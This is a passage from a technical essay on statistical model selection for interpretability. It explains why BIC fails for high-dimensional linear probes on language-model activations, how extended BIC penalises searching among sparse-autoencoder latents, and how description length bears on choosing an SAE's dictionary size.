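With γ = 0, the variable tYX − Z is symmetric with variance 1 + t², so the expectation is (1 + t²)/2 and its minimum is one half, which agrees with Cover's result. As γ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, because labels that follow the inputs closely are easier to separate. At γ = 5, the best possible linear probe would be right about 89% of the time. The threshold, computed numerically, is then about 0.185, so a probe with 3,584 inputs would need roughly 19,400 examples. If a linear boundary in the network's representation separates all true statements from all false ones, the likelihood has no maximum, however much data there is.

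Unequal labels also lower the threshold. When 90% of labels are true and the inputs carry no information, Candès and Sur give a threshold of 0.255, which means the Gemma probe would need about 14,100 examples. They checked this by simulating datasets of 4,000 examples and using linear programming to test whether each was separable. The maximum existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28. A researcher can run the same test on real activations, even if they aren't Gaussian. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian.

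### What BIC reports anyway

Nothing stops us from entering the limiting log-likelihood of zero into the formula. The two scores are

perfect probe: 0 + 3,585 × 6.93 ≈ 24,849

constant guess: 2 × 1,024 × ln 2 + 6.93 ≈ 1,426,

where the guess has one parameter, its offset. BIC prefers the guess by about 23,400, and the scale for Bayes factors calls anything over 10 very strong evidence. But the probe would get the same score for any other labelling, including a random one. Its score therefore contains no information about whether Gemma represents the concept.

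BIC also cannot approximate the evidence accurately here under any prior on the weights. For fixed activations, a candidate's evidence is a probability distribution over the 2^1,024 possible labellings, so it must sum to one. BIC implies evidence of about e^(−12,425) for each labelling, which gives a sum of about e^(−11,715). The unit-information prior, which normally justifies the formula, does not exist here because its covariance would be the inverse of a singular matrix.

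The true evidence sums to one over all possible labellings, so its average is 2^(−1,024), the probability of any given labelling under fair coin flips. With a Gaussian prior, a labelling that follows the main patterns of variation in the activations tends to get more than this average, and an arbitrary labelling tends to get less. The probe can fit the training labels perfectly in either case. If the extended activation vectors were all orthogonal and the prior had the same width in every direction, each labelling would get exactly the average, because knowing one label would not help predict another.

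Probes with fewer parameters than examples can run into a similar obstacle. A perfect fit improves −2 ln L by 2n ln 2 compared with guessing, and no probe can do better. BIC can therefore prefer a probe to the guess only if its parameter count is below about

k = 2n ln 2 / ln n,

which is 205 for 1,024 examples. Read the other way, the formula says that a probe with 3,585 parameters needs about 26,300 examples before BIC could prefer it to guessing. That figure assumes a perfect fit, which again means that no maximum exists. With an average training loss of 0.2 nats per example, the probe would need about 38,400.

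This minimum doesn't depend on how well the probe generalises, because BIC uses only the training data. Probes with more weights than examples can still generalise well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression was often the best of their five baseline methods across datasets, measured on held-out data. Their results show that a probe with 3,585 weights trained on 1,024 examples can be a good detector, but they regularised it, so the results don't show that an unregularised perfect fit would generalise as well.

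### How much data the Laplace approximation needs

Even when there are enough examples for the likelihood to have a maximum, the likelihood around it may be far from Gaussian. Shun and McCullagh suggested in 1995 that the Laplace approximation should be reliable if k grows more slowly than the cube root of n. *On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (2018) describes this as a conjecture that assumes all derivatives of the log-likelihood grow in proportion to n. It also gives an example in which k meets the condition but the error still grows. The example comes from mixed models, where some parameters are informed by only part of the data.

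For logistic regression, the cube was too pessimistic. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, points out that Shun and McCullagh had counted the terms in a sum, which doesn't determine its size. She proves that with Gaussian inputs the first correction to the Laplace formula is at most a constant times k²/n. *Laplace and Saddlepoint Approximations in High Dimensions* (2021) had earlier bounded the error by a multiple of k⁴/n under mild assumptions and k³/n under stronger ones.

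Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, study a different error. They bound the total variation distance between the posterior and its Gaussian approximation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. Their bound is of order k/√n, and they can compute its constants from the data. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* uses a logistic regression model to prove that this distance can be as large as a constant times k/√n, so the rate can't be improved in general. The theorems of Kasprzak and colleagues also require a unique maximum-likelihood fit, so they do not cover the Gemma probe with 1,024 examples. For that probe, k/√n is 112, while the total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

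Katsevich and Katsevich derive correction terms that loosen these requirements. Adding one term reduces the error in the log evidence from order k²/n to k³/n², and each further term multiplies it by another k/n. The table below shows where each rate reaches 1. The constants depend on the model, and an accurate approximation needs a rate well below 1.

| Error rate | Examples at which it reaches 1, with k = 3,585 | Parameters at which it reaches 1, with n = 1,024 |
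|---|---|---|
| k⁴/n | 165 trillion | 6 |
| k³/n | 46 billion | 10 |
| k²/n | 12.9 million | 32 |
| k³/n² (one correction term) | 215,000 | 102 |

An inaccurate approximation can still lead to the right decision if the candidates' scores are far enough apart. Suppose the researcher had 100,000 balanced examples and the probe had an average training loss of 0.3 nats. Its log-likelihood would exceed the guess's by about 39,300 nats, and BIC's penalty would be about 20,600 nats. The ratio k²/n = 129 suggests a Laplace error of a few hundred nats, which would not reverse the result. But the same error could easily reverse a comparison between two large probes whose log evidence differed by 50 nats.

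### Sensitivity to the prior

The prior can matter much more than the Laplace error. Suppose each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, and a researcher doubles all the standard deviations. The prior density near the centre falls by a factor of 2 for each parameter. If the data determine all the parameters and the estimates are small compared with the prior's width, the log evidence falls by almost

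k ln 2 = 3,585 × 0.693 ≈ 2,485 nats.

The log marginal likelihood cannot fall by more than k ln 2 nats, because the wider prior density is everywhere at least 2^(−k) times the narrower one. For the seven-parameter sparse probe in the earlier example, the same change in the prior lowers it by at most 4.9 nats.

With only 1,024 examples, the limit is lower because the likelihood depends on the weights only through 1,024 predicted log odds. Doubling the prior widths can therefore lower the log evidence by at most 1,024 ln 2, or 710 nats. That is still as large as the difference in log-likelihood between a perfect probe and a constant guess.

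Few researchers could say whether a typical weight on an activation should have a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. The difference hardly matters for a small probe, but for a large one the researcher has to either include the prior's width in the candidate's definition or estimate it from the data, and BIC does neither.

### Counting the parameters that the data determine

The usual fix is L2 regularisation, which keeps the fitted weights finite even when the data are separable. As *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* notes, an L2 penalty of strength λ is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights with standard deviation 1/√λ.

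The Jeffreys prior can also be used as a penalty. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) studies this penalty when there are fewer weights than examples. The prior's density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. In the Gemma example that determinant is zero everywhere, so the method can't be used.

The L2 penalty also gives a way to count parameters that are only partly free. Let h_1, h_2, … be the eigenvalues of H, the curvature of the negative log-likelihood without the penalty, measured at the regularised fit. Each h_j says how strongly the data constrain the weights in one direction, and λ says how strongly the penalty does. The effective number of parameters is

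k_eff = Σ h_j / (h_j + λ).

A direction counts as nearly one parameter if the data constrain it much more than the penalty does, and as nearly zero if the penalty constrains it much more. Kasprzak and colleagues write the sum of these counts as the trace of a matrix and call it the effective dimension. An unpenalized offset counts as one more parameter.

Suppose we fit a probe to 1,024 examples with four uncorrelated inputs, whose variances are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. If the predictions are all close to one half, each p_i(1 − p_i) is about ¼, so each eigenvalue is about 256 times the variance of its input.

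| Variance of input | h_j | Share counted at λ = 10 | Share counted at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (k_eff)** | | **1.89** | **0.95** |

The four weights count as about 1.9 parameters with the weaker penalty and 0.9 with the stronger one. For the Gemma probe, the 2,561 or more flat directions add nothing to the count, so the weights count as at most 1,024 parameters, and usually fewer.

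It is tempting to replace k with k_eff in BIC:

−2 ln L(ŵ) + k_eff ln n,

where ŵ is the regularised fit. This gives far more sensible scores. If a regularised Gemma probe had an average training loss of 0.3 nats and 50 effective parameters, including the offset, it would score 614 + 347 = 961, and easily beat the guess's 1,426. With the same loss, it would stay ahead up to about 117 effective parameters.

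The formula is a heuristic, though, because the original derivation does not lead to it. BIC's k ln n came from the determinant of nI, in which each of the k directions contributed a full factor of n. Repeating the Laplace calculation with the Gaussian prior, and leaving out the offset for simplicity, gives

−2 ln Z ≈ −2 ln L(ŵ) + λ‖ŵ‖² + Σ ln(1 + h_j/λ).

In the Laplace formula, each direction adds ln(1 + h_j/λ) to the penalty, whereas in the heuristic it adds h_j/(h_j + λ) times ln n. In the example with λ = 10, the logarithms are 3.28, 1.27, 0.23 and 0, which add up to 4.8. The heuristic's penalty is 1.89 × 6.93, or 13.1. The Laplace formula also includes λ‖ŵ‖², which depends on the fitted weights. The heuristic has no such term.

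The two penalties agree when h_j/λ is close to n in the directions that count towards k_eff and close to zero in the rest. For an input with variance 1, this means λ = ¼, or a prior standard deviation of 2, which is the unit-information prior again. The penalties also agree to leading order if λ stays fixed while n grows, since every nonzero h_j grows in proportion to n. But k_eff then approaches the ordinary parameter count, as Kasprzak and colleagues observe for logistic regression. The heuristic is therefore best justified when there is so much data that regularisation hardly matters.

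Regularisation can also make the Laplace approximation more accurate, because the penalty adds curvature where the data provide none. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) proves that the approximation is accurate if the cube of the effective dimension is much smaller than n, even when the number of parameters is huge. With 1,024 examples, this requires an effective dimension well below 10, so the result would not cover the probe with an effective dimension of 50. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, show that bounds tailored to a problem can be much tighter. In one example, inferring an unknown quantity from indirect measurements, their bounds hold in any number of dimensions. The approximation may therefore still be accurate when the general condition fails, but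 the researcher has no guarantee that it is.

The count also depends on λ, which the researcher has to choose. A weaker penalty lets the weights grow, which pushes the predictions towards 0 and 1, so the eigenvalues h_j shrink along with λ. On separable data, k_eff therefore doesn't approach 3,585 as the penalty disappears. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and, for training sets of this size, kept the one with the best AUC on a held-out fifth of the data. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* instead chooses the strength that maximises the evidence, computed with the curvature that BIC discards.

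## Choosing a few features out of a hundred thousand

A sparse probe on 16 SAE latents avoids most of the trouble with the full linear probe. It has 17 parameters, so 1,024 labelled examples give it about 60 per parameter, and its likelihood usually has a proper maximum. But someone has to pick the 16 latents, and a dictionary of 131,072 allows

C(131,072, 16) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶⁸

different choices. Researchers normally search among these with the same labels that they use to fit the probe. BIC's derivation assumed a short list of candidates, fixed in advance, and its penalty is the same whether the researcher considered 16 latents or all 131,072.

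### The best of many useless latents

Suppose no latent is related to the labels. As in the earlier example, BIC would accept each one with a probability of 0.85%. That risk is small for a single latent named in advance, but in a dictionary of 131,072 independent latents, BIC would accept about 1,100.

The improvement in −2 ln L from a useless latent follows a chi-squared distribution, whose tail falls roughly as exp(−x/2). The largest improvement among W useless latents is therefore a little below 2 ln W, which is 23.6 here. A more exact calculation gives a typical value of about 21. BIC would then prefer the best useless latent to a constant guess by about 14, which counts as very strong evidence.

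If the latent's values are roughly Gaussian, an improvement of 21 in −2 ln L on 1,024 examples corresponds to a training AUC of only 0.58, so a researcher looking at AUC would be less impressed. The problem gets worse as the probe uses more latents. The 16 best useless latents together would improve −2 ln L by about 240, while BIC's penalty for them is 111, so BIC would favor including them.

### Adding a price for the search

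Chen and Chen (2008), in *Extended Bayesian information criteria for model selection with large model spaces*, described ordinary BIC as "too liberal" when there are many possible models. Their remedy changes the prior probabilities of the candidates, which BIC leaves out. If J is a set of k latents and Z_J is the evidence for the probe that uses them, Bayes' theorem gives

P(J | data) ∝ P(J) × Z_J,

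and replacing Z_J with its BIC approximation gives

−2 ln P(J | data) ≈ −2 ln L + k ln n − 2 ln P(J) + constant.

Here k counts only the latents, because the offset adds the same 6.93 to every candidate. Choosing the lowest BIC amounts to giving every set the same prior probability, so the last term makes no difference. There are far more large sets than small ones, so equal probabilities make it about 65,500 times more likely in advance that the right probe has two latents than one.

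Chen and Chen instead make P(J) proportional to C(W, k)^(−γ), where W is the number of latents on offer and γ is a constant, usually between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every size of probe has the same total probability, shared equally among the sets of that size. Substituting this prior gives the extended BIC:

EBIC = −2 ln L + k ln n + 2γ ln C(W, k).

With γ = 0 it is ordinary BIC. For 1,024 examples and 131,072 latents, the two penalties at γ = 1 are as follows.

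| Latents in the probe | BIC penalty | Search penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| 16 | 111 | 316 | 427 |
| 128 | 887 | 2,024 | 2,911 |

The total for 16 latents is well above 240, which is what the best useless latents would gain. For a single latent, the chance that at least one useless latent in the dictionary passes is about 0.4%. With γ = 0.5, about two useless latents would pass on average.

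A strong latent easily overcomes this penalty, since a training AUC of about 0.60 is enough to justify including one latent. Weak latents are more likely to be excluded. In the earlier example of a probe on five latents, BIC would include a sixth with a weight of 0.25 per standard deviation in about 91% of experiments if the researcher had named it beforehand. If she had picked it from the whole dictionary, the penalty for adding it would rise from 6.9 to 26.9, and the extended BIC would include it in about 12% of experiments.

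A perfect fit to 1,024 balanced labels lowers −2 ln L by 1,420 compared with guessing, but at γ = 1 the added penalty for any probe with more than 58 latents is larger than that.

The search penalty depends on how many latents the researcher could have chosen, and she can shorten that list without adding to the penalty if she doesn't look at the labels. One dictionary that Kantamneni and colleagues used has 131,072 latents, of which 193 are active on an average token. 1,024 typical tokens therefore produce about 198,000 activations, or 1.5 per latent, so at most 19,800 latents can be active on ten or more of those tokens. Keeping only those latents lowers the search penalty for choosing 16 from 316 to about 255. A shortlist of 100 latents, chosen from their descriptions, would lower it to 83.

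Using a smaller set of directions also shortens the list. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the activations are as far from Gaussian as possible. The method needs no labels and yields at most one component per dimension, or 768 for GPT-2 small. Liu and Han found these components competitive with public SAEs for sparse probing. The search penalty for choosing 16 of 768 components is only 151.

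### When the extended criterion finds the right latents

Chen and Chen proved that their criterion is consistent for linear regression when the number of available features grows as a power of the sample size, W ≈ n^κ, and

γ > 1 − 1/(2κ).

Each extra latent adds a penalty of about ln n + 2γ ln W, and the best useless latent can improve the fit term by up to about 2 ln W. The inequality above follows from requiring the penalty to exceed that improvement and substituting κ = ln W / ln n.

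In the SAE example κ is 1.7, so γ has to exceed 0.71. Ordinary BIC, with γ = 0, meets the condition only if κ is below one half, which means the list must have fewer than √n latents. With 1,024 examples, that limit is 32. The researcher would need more than 17 billion examples for ordinary BIC to meet the condition with the whole dictionary.

*Selection Consistency of EBIC for GLIM with Non-canonical Links* (2011) recounts that Chen and Chen later extended their result to generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Foygel and Drton (2011), in *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*, proved a version for inputs that are random, as activations are. They also showed that the Laplace approximation is accurate for all small sets of features at once, with a relative error of order √(ln(nW)/n). Their conditions include three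 that matter for SAE latents:

- The number of latents with non-zero weights stays below a fixed limit.
- No small group of latents comes close to being redundant.
- The smallest non-zero weight is much larger than √(ln(nW)/n), which is about 0.14 here.

Correlated latents make the second condition harder to meet. Suppose that a relevant latent improves −2 ln L by about 100 and that another latent has a correlation of 0.99 with it. The other latent will fit the sample better about a quarter of the time. Because each probe uses one latent, their penalties are equal, and the criterion will then select the wrong one. With a correlation of 0.95, this mistake happens about 6% of the time. It hardly matters for a detector, but it does matter for a claim that the network represents the concept through one of the two latents.

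Rare latents violate the same condition, because a latent that is active on one example in 10,000 has almost no variance. Rescaling it to a variance of one gives it a value of about 100 whenever it is active, which makes the theory's constants very large.

The first condition fails if the concept has no sparse code, meaning that information about it is spread thinly over a great many latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried probes with between 1 and 512 latents. On almost every dataset, the test AUC kept rising with the number of latents, usually smoothly. If a handful of latents contained everything relevant, we would expect the curve to flatten once the probe included them. For such concepts there may be no correct set to recover, and the extended BIC selects the latents whose contributions are large enough to detect with the available data.

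*Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features* (Luo and Chen, 2011) lets the number of relevant features grow with the sample size, and its condition on γ is stricter. If we treat 16 relevant latents out of 131,072 as one point on such a growth curve, γ has to exceed 1.23, which is outside the range that Chen and Chen proposed. This calculation applies an asymptotic result to a single finite case, but it suggests that γ = 1 is not too cautious.

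Even a correct set of latents may depend more on the SAE than on the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points. It measures a latent's importance by how much removing it worsens the network's predictions. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in another run. In five other networks, the figure was between 5% and 11%. These results concern importance to the network rather than usefulness to a probe, but a researcher who reports a list of latents should still check whether a second SAE yields a similar list.

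### Tests in which the right answer is known

Foygel and Drton tested the criterion on spam detection. They took 57 real features of emails, such as word frequencies, and added many useless copies made by shuffling the values between emails. They varied the strength of an L1 penalty to get 100 candidate sets of features, refitted each set by maximum likelihood without the penalty, as BIC requires, and let each method choose one. With 600 emails and 1,368 features, the results averaged over 100 repetitions were as follows.

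| Method | Real features found | Useless share of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 33% | 20% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.25 | 22% | 3% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 0.5 | 17% | 0% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 38% | 59% |
| Stability selection | 14% | 4% |

Stability selection keeps the features that an L1-penalised fit chooses repeatedly on random subsamples. Cross-validation found the most real features, but more than half of what it selected was noise, because it aims for good prediction and a useless feature with a small weight does little harm to that. Foygel and Drton judged γ = 0.25 the best compromise, although the consistency condition requires about 0.56 at this size. Some of the 57 real features are only weakly related to spam, so missing them is not always a serious error.

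Luo and Chen's largest simulation is closer to an SAE in scale, with 1,000 observations and 74,622 features. The features were correlated in one of three patterns, and either 9 or 18 of them affected the outcome. A screening step reduced the features to 500 before the criterion was applied. Between 47% and 83% of the features selected with ordinary BIC had no effect on the outcome, compared with at most about 7% with γ = 1.

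However, the extended BIC was less sensitive than BIC. In the hardest setting, features came in blocks of 50 with a correlation of 0.5 within each block, 18 features were relevant, and the signal was weak. The extended BIC found 28% of the relevant features, and BIC found 68%. When the signal was strong, the extended BIC found 88% and BIC found 96%. These results are for linear regression on Gaussian features, so we can't assume the same error rates for latents that are zero on most inputs.

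### Sparse probes on neurons

The search problem is older than SAEs. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* looked for small sets of dimensions that encode grammatical properties, such as tense, in the 768-dimensional vectors of the language model BERT. Trying every set was infeasible, and even adding one dimension at a time up to 50 would have meant training about 38,400 probes for each property. Instead, it fitted a single Gaussian model to all the dimensions and derived the probe for any subset from that model. Across 36 languages, about 35 dimensions were enough on average to capture most of the available information.

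Scoring each subset on held-out data guards against overfitting the weights, but if the search uses those scores at every step, the choice of features gradually overfits the held-out data. An unbiased score for the final subset then requires a third dataset.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied k-sparse probes to the neurons of seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, probing for more than 100 properties of text. They compared several shortcuts for choosing the neurons, including ranking each one by the difference between its average activation on positive and negative examples. They also used an algorithm that, for small k, provably finds the best-fitting set among the neurons that pass an initial filter.

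Such a proof shows that the search didn't miss a better set, but that set may still fit well partly by luck, because the best-fitting of all possible sets gains the most from chance correlations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore scored their probes on separate test data and looked for other evidence. When they switched off a neuron that responded to French text in the smallest model, the model's average loss rose by 8% on French text and barely changed on other text.

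They also warn against reading too much into the number of neurons selected. If one neuron predicts poorly and three predict well, the network may be spreading a single concept over three neurons that each serve several purposes, or the concept may combine simpler ones. In their example, the network might represent a living female soccer player with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Choosing the smallest set also leaves out a neuron that duplicates one already selected, even if the network uses both.

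### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison of sparse SAE probes with ordinary ones. They used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took activations from the last token of each prompt and passed them through public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

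To choose the latents for a probe, they computed for each latent j

|mean of f_j over positive examples − mean of f_j over negative examples|

on the training prompts and kept the k latents with the largest values. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for performance. On these latents they fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the highest validation AUC and uses it on new data. They asked whether this practitioner would do better with SAE probes among the options. They didn't just compare the best test scores because, with enough SAE probes, one would win by luck. With the full training sets, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

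SAE probes did not help on average in harder conditions either. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In some of these settings the practitioner chose an SAE probe for as many as 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve. With randomly flipped labels, which make validation scores unreliable, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations, and the SAE probe again did worse.

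An earlier study by Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. This raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a suitable way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

BIC would have made nearly the opposite choice. With 1,024 examples, a linear probe on all 3,584 activations can never have a better BIC than a constant guess. A probe on 16 latents beats the guess, even under the extended BIC with γ = 1, if its average training loss is below 0.485 nats. That loss corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85 if the probe's scores are Gaussian within each class. So where 16 latents fit reasonably well, both versions of BIC would select them over the full linear probe, although the full probe usually predicted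 better. The extended BIC would also reject every probe that actually used 128 latents, even though these generally outperformed the 16-latent probes.

This is evidence against using BIC to choose a detector. It is weaker evidence against using BIC to decide which latents are related to a concept, because the experiment did not measure that. But two of the researchers' examples show that a real statistical relation can still mislead. One latent responded mainly to punctuation, but it distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI-written texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often. The "living room" latent mentioned earlier had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The extended BIC would accept both latents, correctly as a description of the training data, because a search penalty can only guard against correlations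 that arise by chance in the sample.

### Ties at a perfect validation score

Held-out selection also has a weakness when examples are few. For validation, Kantamneni and colleagues used the AUC on the training data with up to 3 examples, repeatedly held out two examples with 4 to 12, used six-fold cross-validation with 13 to 128, and held out a fifth of the data above that. On the smallest training sets, most methods reached a perfect validation AUC. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, preferring the smallest dictionary and then the largest number of latents. SAE probes therefore won most of the selections at these sizes because of the tie-breaking rule, and those wins are not evidence that they were better.

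AUC is a coarse measure on a small sample. With five positive examples, five negative examples and no tied scores, it can take only 26 values, and a useless probe has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive above every negative. If a researcher scored 131,072 independent useless latents this way, about 520 would have a perfect AUC.

BIC cannot usefully break these ties. If several sets of latents separate the training labels perfectly, the log-likelihood of each approaches zero, and the extended BIC can rank them only by size. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2022) notes a similar problem in linear regression, where the extended BIC is not consistent when the sample size stays fixed and the noise shrinks to zero. Held-out log-likelihood at least distinguishes confident correct predictions from less confident ones,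 but with ten examples it is also very noisy, and there is often too little data to show which method is better.

### Repeating the choice inside each fold

With larger samples, the main risk in held-out selection is using the held-out labels to choose the latents. Suppose a researcher ranks 131,072 independent useless latents on all 1,024 examples, keeps the best 16, and then sets aside a fifth of the data for validation. The 16 latents happen to match the labels across the whole sample, including that fifth. If the latents are roughly Gaussian, the probe's AUC will be about 0.75 on the validation data but 0.5 on new data.

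Ranking the latents again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds, fixes the problem. This method requires no γ and no assumption about correlations between latents, and the expected AUC for useless latents returns to 0.5.

Cross-validation that repeats the search in each fold estimates how well the whole procedure predicts, so it doesn't validate any particular set of latents. Different folds may select different latents and still score equally well. The researcher then knows that the concept can be read from the dictionary, but not which latents encode it.

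### A benchmark with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to measure how often a selected latent is the right one. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead generate artificial activations from known features. Their standard version represents 16,384 features as fixed directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, where a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations, so there are fewer latents than features, as is probably the case for real models.

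F1 measures how well each latent's activity detects the feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's. It combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of occurrences detected), and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Logistic regression probes on the full activations, trained with labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. Their average AUC was 0.9999, which made them look almost flawless even though their F1 left some room for improvement.

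The probes have an advantage in this comparison because they learn from labels and the SAEs do not. But the comparison still shows that a single latent can be an imperfect detector even when the concept is exactly one direction in the activations. Increasing the correlation between features slightly lowered the SAEs' F1, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso connect with earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into one latent.

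The sparse set that the extended BIC is supposed to recover may therefore not exist in the dictionary. If latents mix several features, a probe needs extra latents to cancel the unwanted parts, and a concept that is simple in the network becomes a long list of small weights. The search penalty affects these small weights most. The problem may be more or less severe in real networks than in the simulation, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of features and how strongly they are correlated.

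## Choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

Anyone training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to choose the size of its dictionary and the average number of latents active per token, usually called L0. Reconstruction error cannot determine either number. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained SAEs on a Japanese and English language model and found that the error fell as either number rose. They warn that large values can split one concept across several latents and small values can merge several concepts into one latent, and they call the best balance an open question.

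In practice, researchers train dictionaries of a few sizes and use their judgement to choose one. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector. It used 16 after weighing reconstruction, interpretability and the share of dead latents, which never become active.

### Codes that grow with the data

BIC may look like the natural replacement for this judgement, since a wider dictionary has more weights to penalise. The difficulty is in counting k. SAEs descend from dictionary learning, which models a dataset as

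data = dictionary × codes + error,

where each data vector has its own code, a list saying which entries are active and how strongly. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, point out that these models are nested: a dictionary with one entry fewer is the larger one with an entry that no code uses.

An SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 has 19.2 million decoder weights, because the model's activation vectors have 768 entries. The decoder stays that size as tokens are added, but the codes add 65 fitted numbers per token. After 300 million tokens, the codes contain 19.5 billion numbers, about a thousand times as many as the decoder. BIC assumes that k stays fixed while n grows, but here k/n never falls below 65. More tokens improve the estimate of the dictionary but not the code of a token already seen.

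BIC would choose a useless dictionary if k counted only the SAE's encoder and decoder weights, leaving out the codes because the encoder computes them with a fixed number of weights. With 1,536 entries, one in each direction along each of the 768 axes, an SAE can rebuild every vector exactly by copying it into the code. This SAE would have a perfect fit and a small k.

A statistician could instead average over the possible codes and count only the dictionary's parameters. This requires a probability distribution over the codes, which an ordinary SAE does not provide. It also requires a sum over about 10¹⁹⁵ possible sets of 65 latents for each token.

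### Counting bits instead of parameters

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid the problem by counting the bits in the codes directly. They imagine transmitting the activations to a friend by sending the decoder once and then a code for each token, and they define the description length as the total number of bits sent. Among SAEs whose reconstruction error stays within a chosen tolerance, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

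If D is the number of dictionary entries and B the number of bits used for each activation strength, the code for one token needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits,

because each active latent requires B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to say which latent it is. A wider dictionary usually achieves the same error with fewer active latents, but it costs more to name each one. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, with B = 7.

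| Description | Active numbers per token | Bits per token | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 | 7% of the variance |
| Dense activations | 768 | 5,376 | None |
| One-hot code | 1 | 13,993 | None |

The one-hot code has a separate dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so naming an entry takes 1,999 bits. The published figure of 13,993 bits is 7 times this number, but the bound adds 7 bits instead of multiplying by 7, which gives 2,006. After this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but the one-hot code now has a shorter description than the dense activations.

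The comparison also favours the SAE because only the SAE is lossy. Information theory gives a fairer benchmark: an ideal code for dense activations that also lost 7% of the variance would need at most

768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits,

and fewer if the activations vary more in some directions than in others. So most of the apparent saving from 5,376 bits to 1,405 could come from the lost information. The SAE's figure is an upper bound too. The order of the active latents doesn't matter, and a code that ignores it needs only about 1,100 bits.

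### What the dictionary costs

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the number of bits needed to send the decoder, because it does not grow with the dataset and eventually becomes negligible. Whether it is negligible in a given case depends on the number of tokens. Ramírez and Sapiro round each dictionary weight to steps of 1/√n, since n observations cannot determine it much more precisely. That takes about ½ log₂ n bits per weight, which is BIC's penalty in bits.

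For the GPT-2 dictionary, the cost per token is

25,000 × 768 × ½ log₂ n / n.

This is 0.9 bits with 300 million tokens and 191 bits with one million. These token counts are only illustrations, but they show that omitting the decoder weights matters more when there are fewer tokens. Doubling the dictionary at the same L0 adds one bit per active latent, or 65 bits per token, to the code. With one million tokens, the extra decoder weights add at least another 191 bits per token, so leaving them out misses about three quarters of the increase in code length.

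Rare latents complicate the choice of sample size, as they did for sparse probes. An average latent in this SAE is active on 0.26% of tokens, or about 2,600 in a million. Using 2,600 instead of one million inside the logarithm lowers the penalty from 191 bits to about 109.

### Handwritten digits and split features

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0 and compared settings that reached the same test error. They then rounded the activation strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allowed, to about 5 bits each, and calculated each latent's entropy, the average number of bits an ideal code needs for it.

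The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Narrower SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments of digits, while wider, sparser ones learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The strokes seem the most useful explanation, but that judgement comes from looking at a sample of latents, without ratings from independent judges.

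Counting the bits needed to encode the dictionary could also have shifted the result towards narrower dictionaries. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so every 1,000 entries would add about 104 bits per image.

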